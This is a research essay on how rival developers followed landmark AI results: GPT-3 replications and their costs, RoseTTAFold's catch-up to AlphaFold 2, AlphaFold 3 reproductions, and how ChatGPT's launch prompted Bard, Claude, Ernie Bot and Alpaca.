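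Cottier spent about 500 hours studying these models at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He spent most of that time on public sources and his own estimates, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and surveyed others up to September 2022. Many of his figures are best guesses, some with ranges spanning a factor of ten, and he warns that many of his main conclusions rest on argument and intuition rather than hard evidence.

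He called a model GPT-3-like if it learned by predicting text, used its whole network on every input, had roughly enough training data for its size, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He defined replication more strictly, as training a model from scratch with the same architecture and coming within 2% of the original's scores on the same tests. Most followers instead did what he calls incremental research, which means making a fairly small change to a known method and getting a comparable or better result.

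The table gives his dates and estimates. "Over 1" means that he judged a model to have passed his threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Country | Training finished | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | Attempted replication? | Quality against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | United States | About October 2019 | 175 | 3.1 | – | – |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and others | China | About October 2020 | 207 | 0.5 | No | Fell short |
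| Gopher | DeepMind | Britain | December 2020 | 280 | 5.8 | No | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | About May 2021 | 204 | 0.5 or about 5 (estimates conflict) | No | Perhaps equal |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | About June 2021 | 178 | Over 1 | No | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | United States | About July 2021 | 530 | Over 1 | No | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | About July 2021 | 245 | 3.5 | No | Probably similar, in Chinese |
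| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Independent collective | January 2022 | 20 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Yes | Fell short |
| OPT-175B | Meta | United States | January 2022 | 175 | Over 1 | Yes | Close on benchmarks, probably fell short overall |
| BLOOM | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | France and others | July 2022 | 176 | Over 1 | No | Probably fell short |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, with Zhipu AI | China | Announced August 2022 | 130 | Over 1 | No | Probably better |

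The number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's quality. PanGu-alpha had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. A common approximation of six operations per parameter per token puts PanGu-alpha's training compute at 6 × 207 billion × 40 billion, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP, compared with about 3.15 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Cottier could not tell whether the developers used so little data because they ran out of time or money, or because they hit a technical problem they couldn't fix. They could read in the GPT-3 paper how much data OpenAI had used.

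### Seven months and 23 months

DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, and Cottier is 90% confident that Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after the paper, and he counted it as the first successful explicit replication. Neither figure measures how long the work took, so the better model did not necessarily take less time to make than the copy.

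DeepMind already had a project to scale up language models, and a researcher with experience at OpenAI, before GPT-3 was publicly demonstrated. Geoffrey Irving, last author on the Gopher paper, told Cottier that the group had begun this work soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019. He added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and could have published it about four months sooner than it did. By that estimate, DeepMind had a comparable model, Gopher, 14 months after OpenAI had GPT-3, but only seven months after OpenAI announced it. DeepMind then waited a year before publishing Gopher.

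Meta's project lasted only 78 days, including 33 days of training. It ended in January 2022, about four months before the paper came out, so it must have started around the end of October 2021. That was some 17 months after OpenAI published, or almost three-quarters of the way through the 23 months.

Meta built OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, to give researchers a model they could study, because companies that sold access to such models kept the parameters private (Koura, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022). A company looking for customers has more to gain from a model that beats GPT-3 or works well in Korean than from a copy. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that developers had produced through incremental research before OPT-175B appeared, so its late date is poor evidence that copying GPT-3 was difficult.

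It is doubtful whether Meta succeeded. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, just close enough to meet Cottier's definition, but users complained that it was much worse in practice. Cottier told readers who raised this that he would probably not count it as a successful replication if he were starting again. In January 2023 he added a note to the study saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3. Some of the complaints may have come from people comparing OPT-175B with the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold in 2022, which differed from the 2020 original. But if OPT-175B doesn't count, none of the explicit attempts Cottier knew of had succeeded, so 23 months is only a minimum.

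### Why DeepMind and Google had not built one already

Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but hadn't realized how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. He thinks OpenAI paid the most attention to scale, DeepMind less and Google least. This matches the order in which they built their models, since Google did not surpass GPT-3 until PaLM, about 18 months after OpenAI's paper.

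These are the kind of followers Wiener had in mind. They had good laboratories and a doubt that someone else's success could remove. If Cottier is right, GPT-3 mainly led them to commit sooner. He doubts that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 had a significant effect on the top developers.

Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, gave him a different impression. She said Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI, but it was unclear whether Google would have made this a priority. She thought GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but didn't think it had surprised researchers. If her colleagues agreed, they already thought such a model was possible and doubted only that it was worth building. GPT-3 would then have raised their estimate of the prize, as China's progress towards the hydrogen bomb raised de Gaulle's. A larger prize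 would likewise have brought in the ten-approach team that stayed out, even if the team had been no more convinced that success was possible.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the largest factor that sped up followers, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software. OpenAI had deliberately made the GPT-3 paper dull and published it without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their peak until 11 July, and peaked in the week of 19 July, after people with access to the model began posting its outputs on Twitter. Many of the most popular posts showed it writing working software. OpenAI had published the method seven weeks earlier, so people were reacting to what the model could do rather than to the method.

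It is less clear whether the excitement changed what laboratories did. Cottier is very uncertain whether it strongly influenced the leading developers, and he could not separate its effects from those of the paper or of inside knowledge. DeepMind's researchers would have learned about GPT-3 without Twitter. Publicity may have mattered more to firms further from the centre of the field. Naver brought in a supercomputer in October 2020, three months after the surge of interest, and announced HyperCLOVA the following May, but it may have planned the purchase before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of GPT-3.

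### How soon another developer would have got there

GPT-3's effect on rival developers depends partly on how soon they would have reached the same result on their own. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken six months to either build a model with GPT-3's capabilities or discover the scaling laws behind it. His 90% interval is 1 to 18 months.

He started by asking how early GPT-3 had come. Extrapolating the average growth in training compute up to that point suggested that a model of its size should have appeared about 25 months later than it did. Models well above the average were common, however, and allowing for them cut this to two months. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory guessed that GPT-3 had pushed others in the same direction about a year sooner. He gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

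0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

He then lowered the result to six months, partly because of Turc's comments and partly because he thought the compute trend did not fully capture the growing interest in large language models since 2018. The estimate therefore depends heavily on his judgment. With equal weights, the same three inputs would have given 13 months before the final adjustment.

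Cottier uses the same six-month figure for how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google, but the two quantities could differ. If GPT-3 brought Gopher forward by six months, DeepMind would otherwise have finished it in about June 2021, 13 months after OpenAI's paper. Another developer might have built a comparable model sooner, or found the scaling laws without training such a large model. But a developer that matched GPT-3 within six months of May 2020, without the paper, would have been faster than any of the followers that had it.

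He concludes that independent discovery played no significant part, partly because nobody announced a GPT-3-like model for a year. DeepMind's Gopher weakens that argument, because the company had the model for a year without announcing it. OpenAI's staff took the possibility of independent discovery seriously. One senior member recalled "white-knuckling it", worried that a rival would publish first while the company held back the GPT-3 paper.

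### What the copy cost

Cottier's cost estimates seem to show that Meta saved a lot of money by following OpenAI. The table gives his best guesses, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | GPT-3 ÷ OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) | 7.1 |
| Total compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) | 8.2 |
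| Total ÷ final run | 4.1 | 3.5 | – |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people | 2.3 |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days | 1.2 |

Subtracting the final runs leaves $37 million of other compute for GPT-3 and $4.3 million for OPT-175B. Cottier didn't measure how much either company spent on experiments, so the difference doesn't show how much search cost Meta avoided. For both companies, he assumed that total compute costs about three times as much as the final run, with a range of two to five, based on his intuition and one researcher's opinion. The ratios of 4.1 and 3.5 probably differ because of how he combined the wide ranges, so they aren't evidence about whether Meta searched less than OpenAI.

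He cites one measured ratio, which comes from the computing hours EleutherAI reported for GPT-NeoX-20B. About a third went on preliminary work, so the total was 1.5 times the final run. Stella Biderman, one of the project's main contributors, told him that this ratio was exceptional. The team had already trained several smaller models, including one with 6 billion parameters, and lacked the resources to do as much testing as it should have. She thought the team had probably been a bit lucky. Without a comparable figure for OpenAI, we can't tell how much of the saving came from following someone else.

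Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, while Meta used the newer A100, which cost about the same to rent when Cottier compared them. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations a second, 2.5 times as many as a V100, and the larger version has 2.5 times the memory, so a developer needs fewer chips to hold a model. Cottier concludes that the A100 can be up to six times more efficient. With a sixfold gain, GPT-3's final run would have cost $2 million on Meta's chips, which is within his range for the cost of OPT-175B's final run.

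But the sixfold figure may overstate the chips' contribution. OpenAI reportedly reached 21% of its chips' peak speed during training, while Meta reached 47%. Multiplying this 2.2-fold gain in utilization by the 2.5-fold gain in peak speed gives 5.6, which again accounts for most of the fall in cost. The developers may have measured these percentages differently. The newer chips' extra memory probably explains part of the gain in utilization, and some of the rest came from software. Meta used Megatron-LM, an open-source Nvidia program for splitting a model across many chips, which followers could have used even if OpenAI had never demonstrated GPT-3.

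Koura and colleagues report that developing OPT-175B had one-seventh the carbon footprint of GPT-3. This fits the cost estimates, but emissions also depend on where a company gets its electricity. And if OPT-175B was a worse model, the money Meta spent did not buy an equivalent of GPT-3.

The details OpenAI published saved later teams relatively little. Cottier estimates that knowing all the hyperparameters of a GPT-3-like model saves 8% of the total compute needed to replicate it (range 1 to 20%). On Meta's budget, that is about half a million dollars. He thinks EleutherAI saved about a month by using OpenAI's settings, but the lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks.

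Copying also meant repeating OpenAI's mistakes. In March 2022 DeepMind published revised scaling laws, which predict a model's loss (a measure of its error in predicting text) from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, has a predicted loss of 2.0025. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss. By the earlier approximation, training it takes 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion, or about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took. Equal loss does not guarantee equal performance on every task, but DeepMind's Chinchilla, built on the new laws, clearly beat Gopher with the same compute.

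A follower that copied GPT-3's proportions therefore used about three times as much compute as it needed. OpenAI's success showed developers a design that worked, and may have made them slower to look for one that needed less compute. In the ten-approach example, only one approach works, so a team that finds it can stop looking. But more than one design could match GPT-3's performance, and a follower that used a different one could have saved more compute than a follower that replicated GPT-3.

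### What remained hard

Cottier thinks the main obstacle for followers is access to compute, and the second is machine-learning and engineering expertise. He estimates that the average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, though salaries don't fully reflect how hard it is to find the right people. He is 85% confident that nobody outside well-funded AI companies, or collaborations with them, publicly produced a GPT-3-like model in the two years after the GPT-3 paper. BLOOM came from one such collaboration, which received computing time worth about $3 million from French state agencies.

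Expertise can replace some of the money. Cottier estimates that a project with $2 million for compute could have built a model as good as GPT-3 by May 2022 only if it had the staff and hardware of a leading laboratory. With $10 million, four people with two years of combined experience on billion-parameter models could have done it, because they could afford to use their chips less efficiently and make more failed attempts. Both teams would have known that GPT-3 worked and how OpenAI had designed it.

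Koura and colleagues at Meta released a logbook of the infrastructure problems they met while building OPT-175B, which gives some idea of what the expertise was for. Meta had a published design to follow, but it still had to keep a very large training run going. About 40% of the people on the teams Cottier studied worked on this kind of engineering. One researcher told him that a developer needs enough compute to train a model several times, since the first try will probably fail. A demonstration would not have prevented these failures, so they are part of the execution cost, even though in the accounts they look like failed experiments.

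EleutherAI, a collective, had much less money than Meta. It set out to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at 20 billion parameters, so Cottier classes its attempt as a failure. It started with free computing time from Google, which was not enough. CoreWeave, a cloud company, then let it use Nvidia chips for free in return for help testing them and advice on what training large models required. EleutherAI paid essentially nothing, and two people did most of the work on the model.

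Sid Black, the largest contributor, told Cottier that the team had run short of compute rather than ability, and that it could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips. CoreWeave's budget and a worldwide chip shortage limited how many it could offer. After reading a draft of the study, Black estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the necessary talent.

If Black is right, EleutherAI, a small unpaid group, had learned enough from OpenAI's demonstration, the published papers and its own smaller models to attempt GPT-3, but didn't have the chips. That would suggest that an existence proof helps but doesn't remove the need for compute. Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-NeoX-20B range from about a sixth to a third of GPT-3's. But the team might have lacked more than compute. Cottier puts the chance that it would have succeeded by February 2022 with enough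 compute at 65% in one place and at only "more than 20%" in another. He expects that it would have met problems at 175 billion parameters that it had not seen at 20 billion.

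## AlphaFold 2 and a rival built before its method was published

OpenAI published GPT-3's design and settings, so we can't tell how well the groups that followed would have done with less information. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the closest AI has come to a capability demonstrated without a published method. For more than seven months after DeepMind presented it, other researchers had only the results and an outline of the method. In that time, a university group built a rival that was nearly as accurate.

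A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the sequence easily, but they may need years of experiments to find the shape. Every two years since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested how well computers can predict the shape from the sequence. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes nobody has published, and the assessors don't know which team made which prediction.

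Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) helped to assess CASP14, held in 2020, and describe it in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. The main CASP score is roughly the percentage of the protein that the program puts in the right place. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, close to the accuracy of experiments. On the hardest proteins, it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions scored below 60.

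The results were so good that one assessor said the unnamed team was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas's group entered a protein whose structure it had failed to work out from its data for almost a decade. AlphaFold 2's prediction allowed the group to solve the structure, which made the existence proof unusually credible because nobody could have looked up the answer.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy also surprised experts. Mohammed AlQuraishi (2020), who builds prediction programs himself, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he had not expected such accuracy until the end of the decade. He made an argument much like Wiener's. Before AlphaFold 2, researchers didn't know whether there was a solution they could find. Now that they knew there was, he thought most of the remaining problems in predicting structures were engineering problems, though some might take more work than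 the original one.

### What DeepMind disclosed

DeepMind had also won CASP13 in 2018 with an earlier AlphaFold, though by a smaller margin. According to AlQuraishi, DeepMind's two talks there gave enough detail for many groups to reproduce the results right away. He complained that its talk at CASP14 was "heavy on ideas and insinuations but almost entirely devoid of detail".

The group that built the rival, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, listed what it had learned from the conference. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, give five points:

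- AlphaFold 2 read the aligned sequences of related proteins directly, where earlier programs had used statistics computed from them. (Amino acids that change together across related proteins are often in contact.)
- It used attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of the chain to each other, in place of a method better suited to neighbouring parts.
- It had two tracks, one for the sequences and one for the distances between amino acids, and passed information back and forth between them.
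- It then refined the positions of the atoms with a module that respects rotation, so that turning the protein turns the answer and changes nothing else.
- DeepMind trained it end to end, using errors in the final structure to adjust every parameter in the network.

DeepMind's talk is an outline on the ladder of information. It proved that the goal was reachable and narrowed the range of methods to try. Most of the ideas were already in circulation, and the talk showed which were worth combining. AlQuraishi had published an end-to-end program and had spent two years working on networks that respect rotation. But neither his program nor a similar one by another group had been competitive, so a sensible researcher might have given up on the end-to-end approach.

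The outline still left plenty of room for error. AlQuraishi wrongly guessed that AlphaFold 2 turned its table of distances into a rough cloud of points before refining it. The refining module starts with every amino acid at the same point, according to the method paper by Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

### Building RoseTTAFold

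Minkyung Baek led the work in Baker's laboratory. GeekWire reports that Baker told Science it was "really based on" DeepMind's advances. The group tried networks with different combinations of the five features. Because DeepMind had not published its method, the group also tried many ways to pass information between the parts of a network. This produced a two-track program that did considerably better than trRosetta, the program it had used for its CASP14 entries.

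Baek and colleagues then departed from the outline by adding a third track for three-dimensional positions. As they understood AlphaFold 2, its network processed positions only after it had finished with the sequences and distances. In their own network, all three tracks exchanged information throughout. With the same training data, this three-track network, which they named RoseTTAFold, beat the two-track one.

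They made another discovery because their chips had too little memory to hold a large protein during training. They trained the network on pieces of up to 260 amino acids instead, and later found that combining predictions from many such pieces gave more accurate results than predicting the whole protein at once.

One of DeepMind's five features, producing the structure end to end, did not help Baek and colleagues as much as they might have hoped. Their end-to-end version was less accurate than another they built, which passed the network's predictions to Rosetta, their laboratory's older modelling software. They attributed this to limited computer memory and to the end-to-end version's neglect of side chains (the parts that differ from one amino acid to another), and still expected that version to be at least as good eventually. Knowing what worked for the leading group may not help a group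 with less hardware.

RoseTTAFold's paper came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's and about seven and a half months after the CASP14 conference opened. But the program had been taking part in CAMEO, a continuous blind test of prediction programs, since 15 May, so the group had a working system within five and a half months of the conference opening. On the 69 medium and hard proteins that CAMEO released over the next five weeks, RoseTTAFold beat all the other programs tested. DeepMind had made its CASP14 predictions between May and July 2020, so RoseTTAFold was about a year behind AlphaFold 2.

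AlQuraishi (2021), in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, rejects the idea that competition forced DeepMind to release its code, though the shared publication date might suggest that it did. He had reviewed DeepMind's papers, and wrote that the company had planned to release the code well before Baker's group made its own work public.

### The missing ten points

Epoch AI compared RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins by average TM-score, which measures how well a predicted shape matches the true one, with 100% being a perfect match. It read scores of 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2 off a chart in the RoseTTAFold paper, so RoseTTAFold fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much.

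RoseTTAFold's predictions were still good enough for some purposes. Baek and colleagues took four sets of X-ray data that researchers had failed to solve using known structures, and solved all four with RoseTTAFold's predictions. Predictions from trRosetta had not been good enough for this.

It is tempting to put the ten points down to the details DeepMind left out. Jumper and colleagues describe several that the five-point list lacks:

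- The network updates distances in triangles, since the distance between two amino acids is limited by their distances to a third.
- During training, it measures errors from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn, which favours getting local arrangements right.
- It feeds its own output back in for further passes, which DeepMind calls recycling and says contributes markedly to accuracy.
- DeepMind had an early version predict about 350,000 structures, then trained the final version on the most reliable of these as well as on real ones.

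Baker's group came close to finding recycling independently. It fed predicted structures back into the trained network as if they were known structures. Some of the results were more accurate, but the program couldn't reliably identify which ones. DeepMind had built recycling into AlphaFold 2's training.

However, missing details were only one of three reasons Baek and colleagues suggested for the gap. Another was that limited hardware had kept their models small. They also thought DeepMind might have gained accuracy by using more computing for each prediction, since it had reported running several chips for days, while RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on one chip once it had found the related sequences.

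Some of the computing that DeepMind used for AlphaFold 2 was unnecessary, so a rival that tried to match it would have wasted money. The amount had puzzled AlQuraishi, who could see nothing in the design that needed so much. After CASP14, DeepMind found that it could stop averaging over repeated runs with different selections of sequences and lose almost no accuracy, which made predictions eight times faster.

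Later work by Baker's group suggests that the details of DeepMind's method mattered a good deal. In 2023 the group released RoseTTAFold2, which adopted recycling during training, DeepMind's way of measuring errors, and training on structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted. The group reported that RoseTTAFold2 was about as accurate as AlphaFold 2 on single proteins. But training on AlphaFold 2's predictions is a form of distillation, so DeepMind's published method doesn't fully explain how the gap closed.

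### Did the follower use less compute?

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. That would mean that Baker's group got most of the accuracy for half the compute, but the estimate for RoseTTAFold is fragile. It assumes that 64 Nvidia V100 chips ran for four weeks at 30% of their peak speed. To get 1.4 × 10²¹ from those figures, the peak has to be about 30 trillion operations a second, which is the V100's speed without its special circuits for multiplying matrices. With those circuits the peak is 125 trillion, and the calculation becomes

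64 × 2.42 million seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

or nearly twice the figure for AlphaFold 2. The truth could lie anywhere between, because this kind of network may not make good use of the special circuits. So we don't know which program took more compute to train.

Neither figure includes failed experiments, where a demonstration ought to save the most compute. Baker's group clearly still had to search for a method that worked, and the paper doesn't report how much compute that took. But even by the higher estimate, each attempt took less than a fiftieth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, so a university laboratory could fail several times.

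### A well-prepared follower

Baker's laboratory was about as well placed to follow DeepMind as any group could be. It came second at CASP14, had decades of experience and its own modelling software, and had backers including Microsoft and Schmidt Futures, according to Haydon, in *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*. Every other team at CASP14 saw the same results and could hear the same talk, but none of the other programs on CAMEO had caught up with RoseTTAFold by June 2021. Some teams may have preferred to wait for DeepMind's paper.

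Some researchers may also have given up. AlQuraishi warned academics that competing with DeepMind on its chosen problems was risky, and that those who mainly wanted to do good in the world might find it redundant. He expected people in his field to make small refinements or leave. Choi's model includes this discouraging effect. If other groups dropped promising work, that would also fit Merton's account of why some discoveries have only one discoverer. But until DeepMind released its program, a second program that anyone could use was still worth having, and Baker's group made its own freely available.

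AlQuraishi's forecasts give a rough idea of what would have happened without AlphaFold 2. In 2018 he predicted that the median CASP score would be between 70 and 90 by 2022, and in 2020 he thought the second-best group was about on course for that accuracy. RoseTTAFold's 80% in 2021 falls in that range. TM-scores and CASP scores aren't interchangeable, and this is one person's forecast, but it suggests that RoseTTAFold arrived perhaps a year early. Baker's group did not reproduce AlphaFold 2's own accuracy in 2021, and AlQuraishi had expected that level of accuracy much later.

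We can't tell how much of that year to credit to the proof and how much to the outline. Baker's group already worked on structure prediction full time and would have kept going, so the proof didn't remove a long delay. It may have made the group willing to replace a program that had just come second. The group learned from the outline what to replace the program with, and the paper describes the work as a series of experiments on the five features. The CASP14 scores alone would presumably have helped much less.

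### AlphaFold 3: a recipe without the code

In May 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This time the paper described the method in detail, but the companies withheld the code and the trained parameters and offered a website with a daily limit on predictions. They released the code in November 2024 and gave academics access to the parameters for non-commercial use.

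Three groups reported roughly matching AlphaFold 3's accuracy within eight months of its paper. Chai Discovery, an American startup, released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the paper. The company reported that Chai-1 placed 77% of the small molecules in a standard test correctly, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November and claimed accuracy at AlphaFold 3's level. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, described its reproduction, Protenix, in January 2025 and also reported comparable accuracy. Protenix's developers had to correct errors in the published description of AlphaFold 3 and resolve ambiguous steps, so even a detailed description left them some problems to solve.

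These followers took about as long as Baker's group had, or somewhat less, but they matched the leader, whereas Baker's group had finished ten points behind. We would expect this if the details DeepMind left out in 2020 improved accuracy a lot. But the comparison overstates the value of having the method, because followers in 2024 had other advantages. They could start from AlphaFold 2's published code, and more people and money had entered the field. Feasibility was also in less doubt, because Baker's group had already published a program that handled the same range of molecules less accurately.

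Open models have since gone beyond AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, and in early 2026 ByteDance reported that a new version of its Protenix model beat AlphaFold 3 with training data from the same period and a similar model size. But a private system may now be ahead again. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced one that it says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test with unfamiliar molecules. It published the results but very little about the method, so groups trying to reproduce the system have less to work from than Baker's group had after CASP14.

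## ChatGPT as proof of demand: investment and hiring

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, surprised specialists mostly by how many people wanted it, whereas AlphaFold 2 had surprised them by what it could do. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution* (Carpenter, 2022) reports that more than a million people tried it within six days, and *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) cites estimates of 100 million users in January 2023. Rival companies could already read how OpenAI trained such models, and some had their own chatbots. The launch therefore shows how companies react when they learn a great deal about demand but little about technique.

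### A method already in print

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., March 2022) described how OpenAI had corrected this in GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the first model to produce answers that the second scored more highly. It called the resulting models InstructGPT.

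The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the final stage of training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues said that the whole effort, including data collection and experimental runs, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had. A company that already had a large language model could therefore turn it into an assistant quite cheaply, using instructions that OpenAI had published eight months before ChatGPT.

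OpenAI (2022) said at the launch that it had trained ChatGPT with "the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in data collection. Trainers had written whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from earlier models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use. His colleague Liam Fedus said the conversations had helped a lot. So rivals learned one useful technique from OpenAI, which was to train on such conversations.

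OpenAI did not know how popular a chatbot would be until it released ChatGPT, so it learned about the demand at the same time as its competitors. TechYes (2024) reports that OpenAI's team saw the project as a risky bet with no successful precedents, and that some members wanted to wait for GPT-4. Months after the launch, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, told Heaven that the company still didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

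*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) compares ChatGPT's launch to that of Netscape Navigator, which introduced most people to the internet in 1994, although web browsers had existed since 1990. In the ten-approach example, a team already certain it could build the product would expect the work to cost 25.5 units. It would not start if it valued the product at 20 units, but it would if a rival's launch convinced it that the product was worth 40.

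### What Google, Anthropic and Baidu already had

In December 2022, Google's management declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, reassigned teams from research and other departments to develop AI products before a conference the following May. Grant and Metz, who reported this in The New York Times, wrote that Google had already built a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT. Google had a commercial reason to hold back, because advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue and people who get a complete answer have less reason to click on an advert. A chatbot that made false or offensive statements could also damage its reputation.

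On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA. He wrote in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* that the company had unveiled LaMDA two years earlier. NDTV later quoted him as saying that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He has an interest in making Google look only slightly late, but he also said that its chatbot still had many problems and that he took ChatGPT's launch as a sign that "the window had shifted". Millions of people used ChatGPT even though it also made things up, so Google presumably learned both how much the public wanted a chatbot and how many mistakes people would tolerate.

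Anthropic had less to learn about whether a chatbot would work or sell. *Inside Anthropic* (Perrigo) reports that the company finished training its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, thought releasing Claude could make Anthropic rich and famous, but he worried about the consequences and held it back. He later said he had feared starting an "arms race" that would leave too little time to make such systems safe, NDTV reports. The race began anyway after ChatGPT came out, which seems to have removed his reason for waiting, and Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023.

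The Chinese search company Baidu had been developing its Ernie language models since 2019. On 7 February 2023, it told Global Times that its chatbot, Ernie Bot, was "doing a sprint before finally going online" and might start testing early to keep up with Google and Microsoft (*China's Baidu plans to launch ChatGPT*, 2023). Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, presented it on 16 March using recorded videos. He admitted that it wasn't perfect and said Baidu was unveiling it "because the market demands it" (Inquirer, *China's answer to ChatGPT?*, 2023). He also called it a natural continuation of years of work. The two statements are compatible if the models came from the earlier research and ChatGPT prompted the timing of the launch. Investors were disappointed, and Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

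The table separates what existed before ChatGPT from what followed. It includes ChatGLM-6B, a small chatbot that Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI released for anyone to download, and Alpaca, a Stanford University project.

| Chatbot | In place before 30 November 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | LaMDA, unveiled in 2021 | Announced 6 February 2023 |
| Alpaca | The OpenAI model it learned from, on sale for two days | Published 13 March 2023 |
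| Claude | A trained chatbot, from summer 2022 | Released 14 March 2023 |
| ChatGLM-6B | GLM-130B, a larger model from the same group | Released 14 March 2023 |
| Ernie Bot | Ernie language models, from 2019 | Presented 16 March 2023; open to the public in August |

Of these five, only Alpaca clearly began after ChatGPT. The others built on their developers' existing models or research, so the three or four months to launch don't measure how long it takes to build a chatbot from scratch. Ernie Bot's dates are also misleading in the other direction, because it reached the general public only in August 2023. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the late start of Chinese chatbots to heavy regulatory requirements.

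### Alpaca for less than 600 dollars

Of the efforts to follow OpenAI, Alpaca looks the cheapest. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (*Alpaca*, 2023) wanted a model that followed instructions and that academics could afford to study. They started with LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had just released to researchers, and paid OpenAI less than $500 to have text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They then trained LLaMA to imitate these examples, which took three hours on eight A100 chips that would cost less than $100 to rent.

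Five of the students compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Taori and colleagues were surprised by the result, but cautioned that the test was limited in scale and variety. Alpaca also made things up more often than they wanted. For example, it gave the wrong capital for Tanzania.

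The $600 covers only the last step of making a chatbot. That step took 24 chip-hours (three hours on eight chips), while Meta reported using about 82,000 chip-hours on the same kind of chip to train LLaMA 7B. OpenAI had also paid contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers, and Alpaca got some of the benefit through distillation. A group that knew only that ChatGPT existed, and had neither Meta's model nor answers from OpenAI's, could not have done the same for $600.

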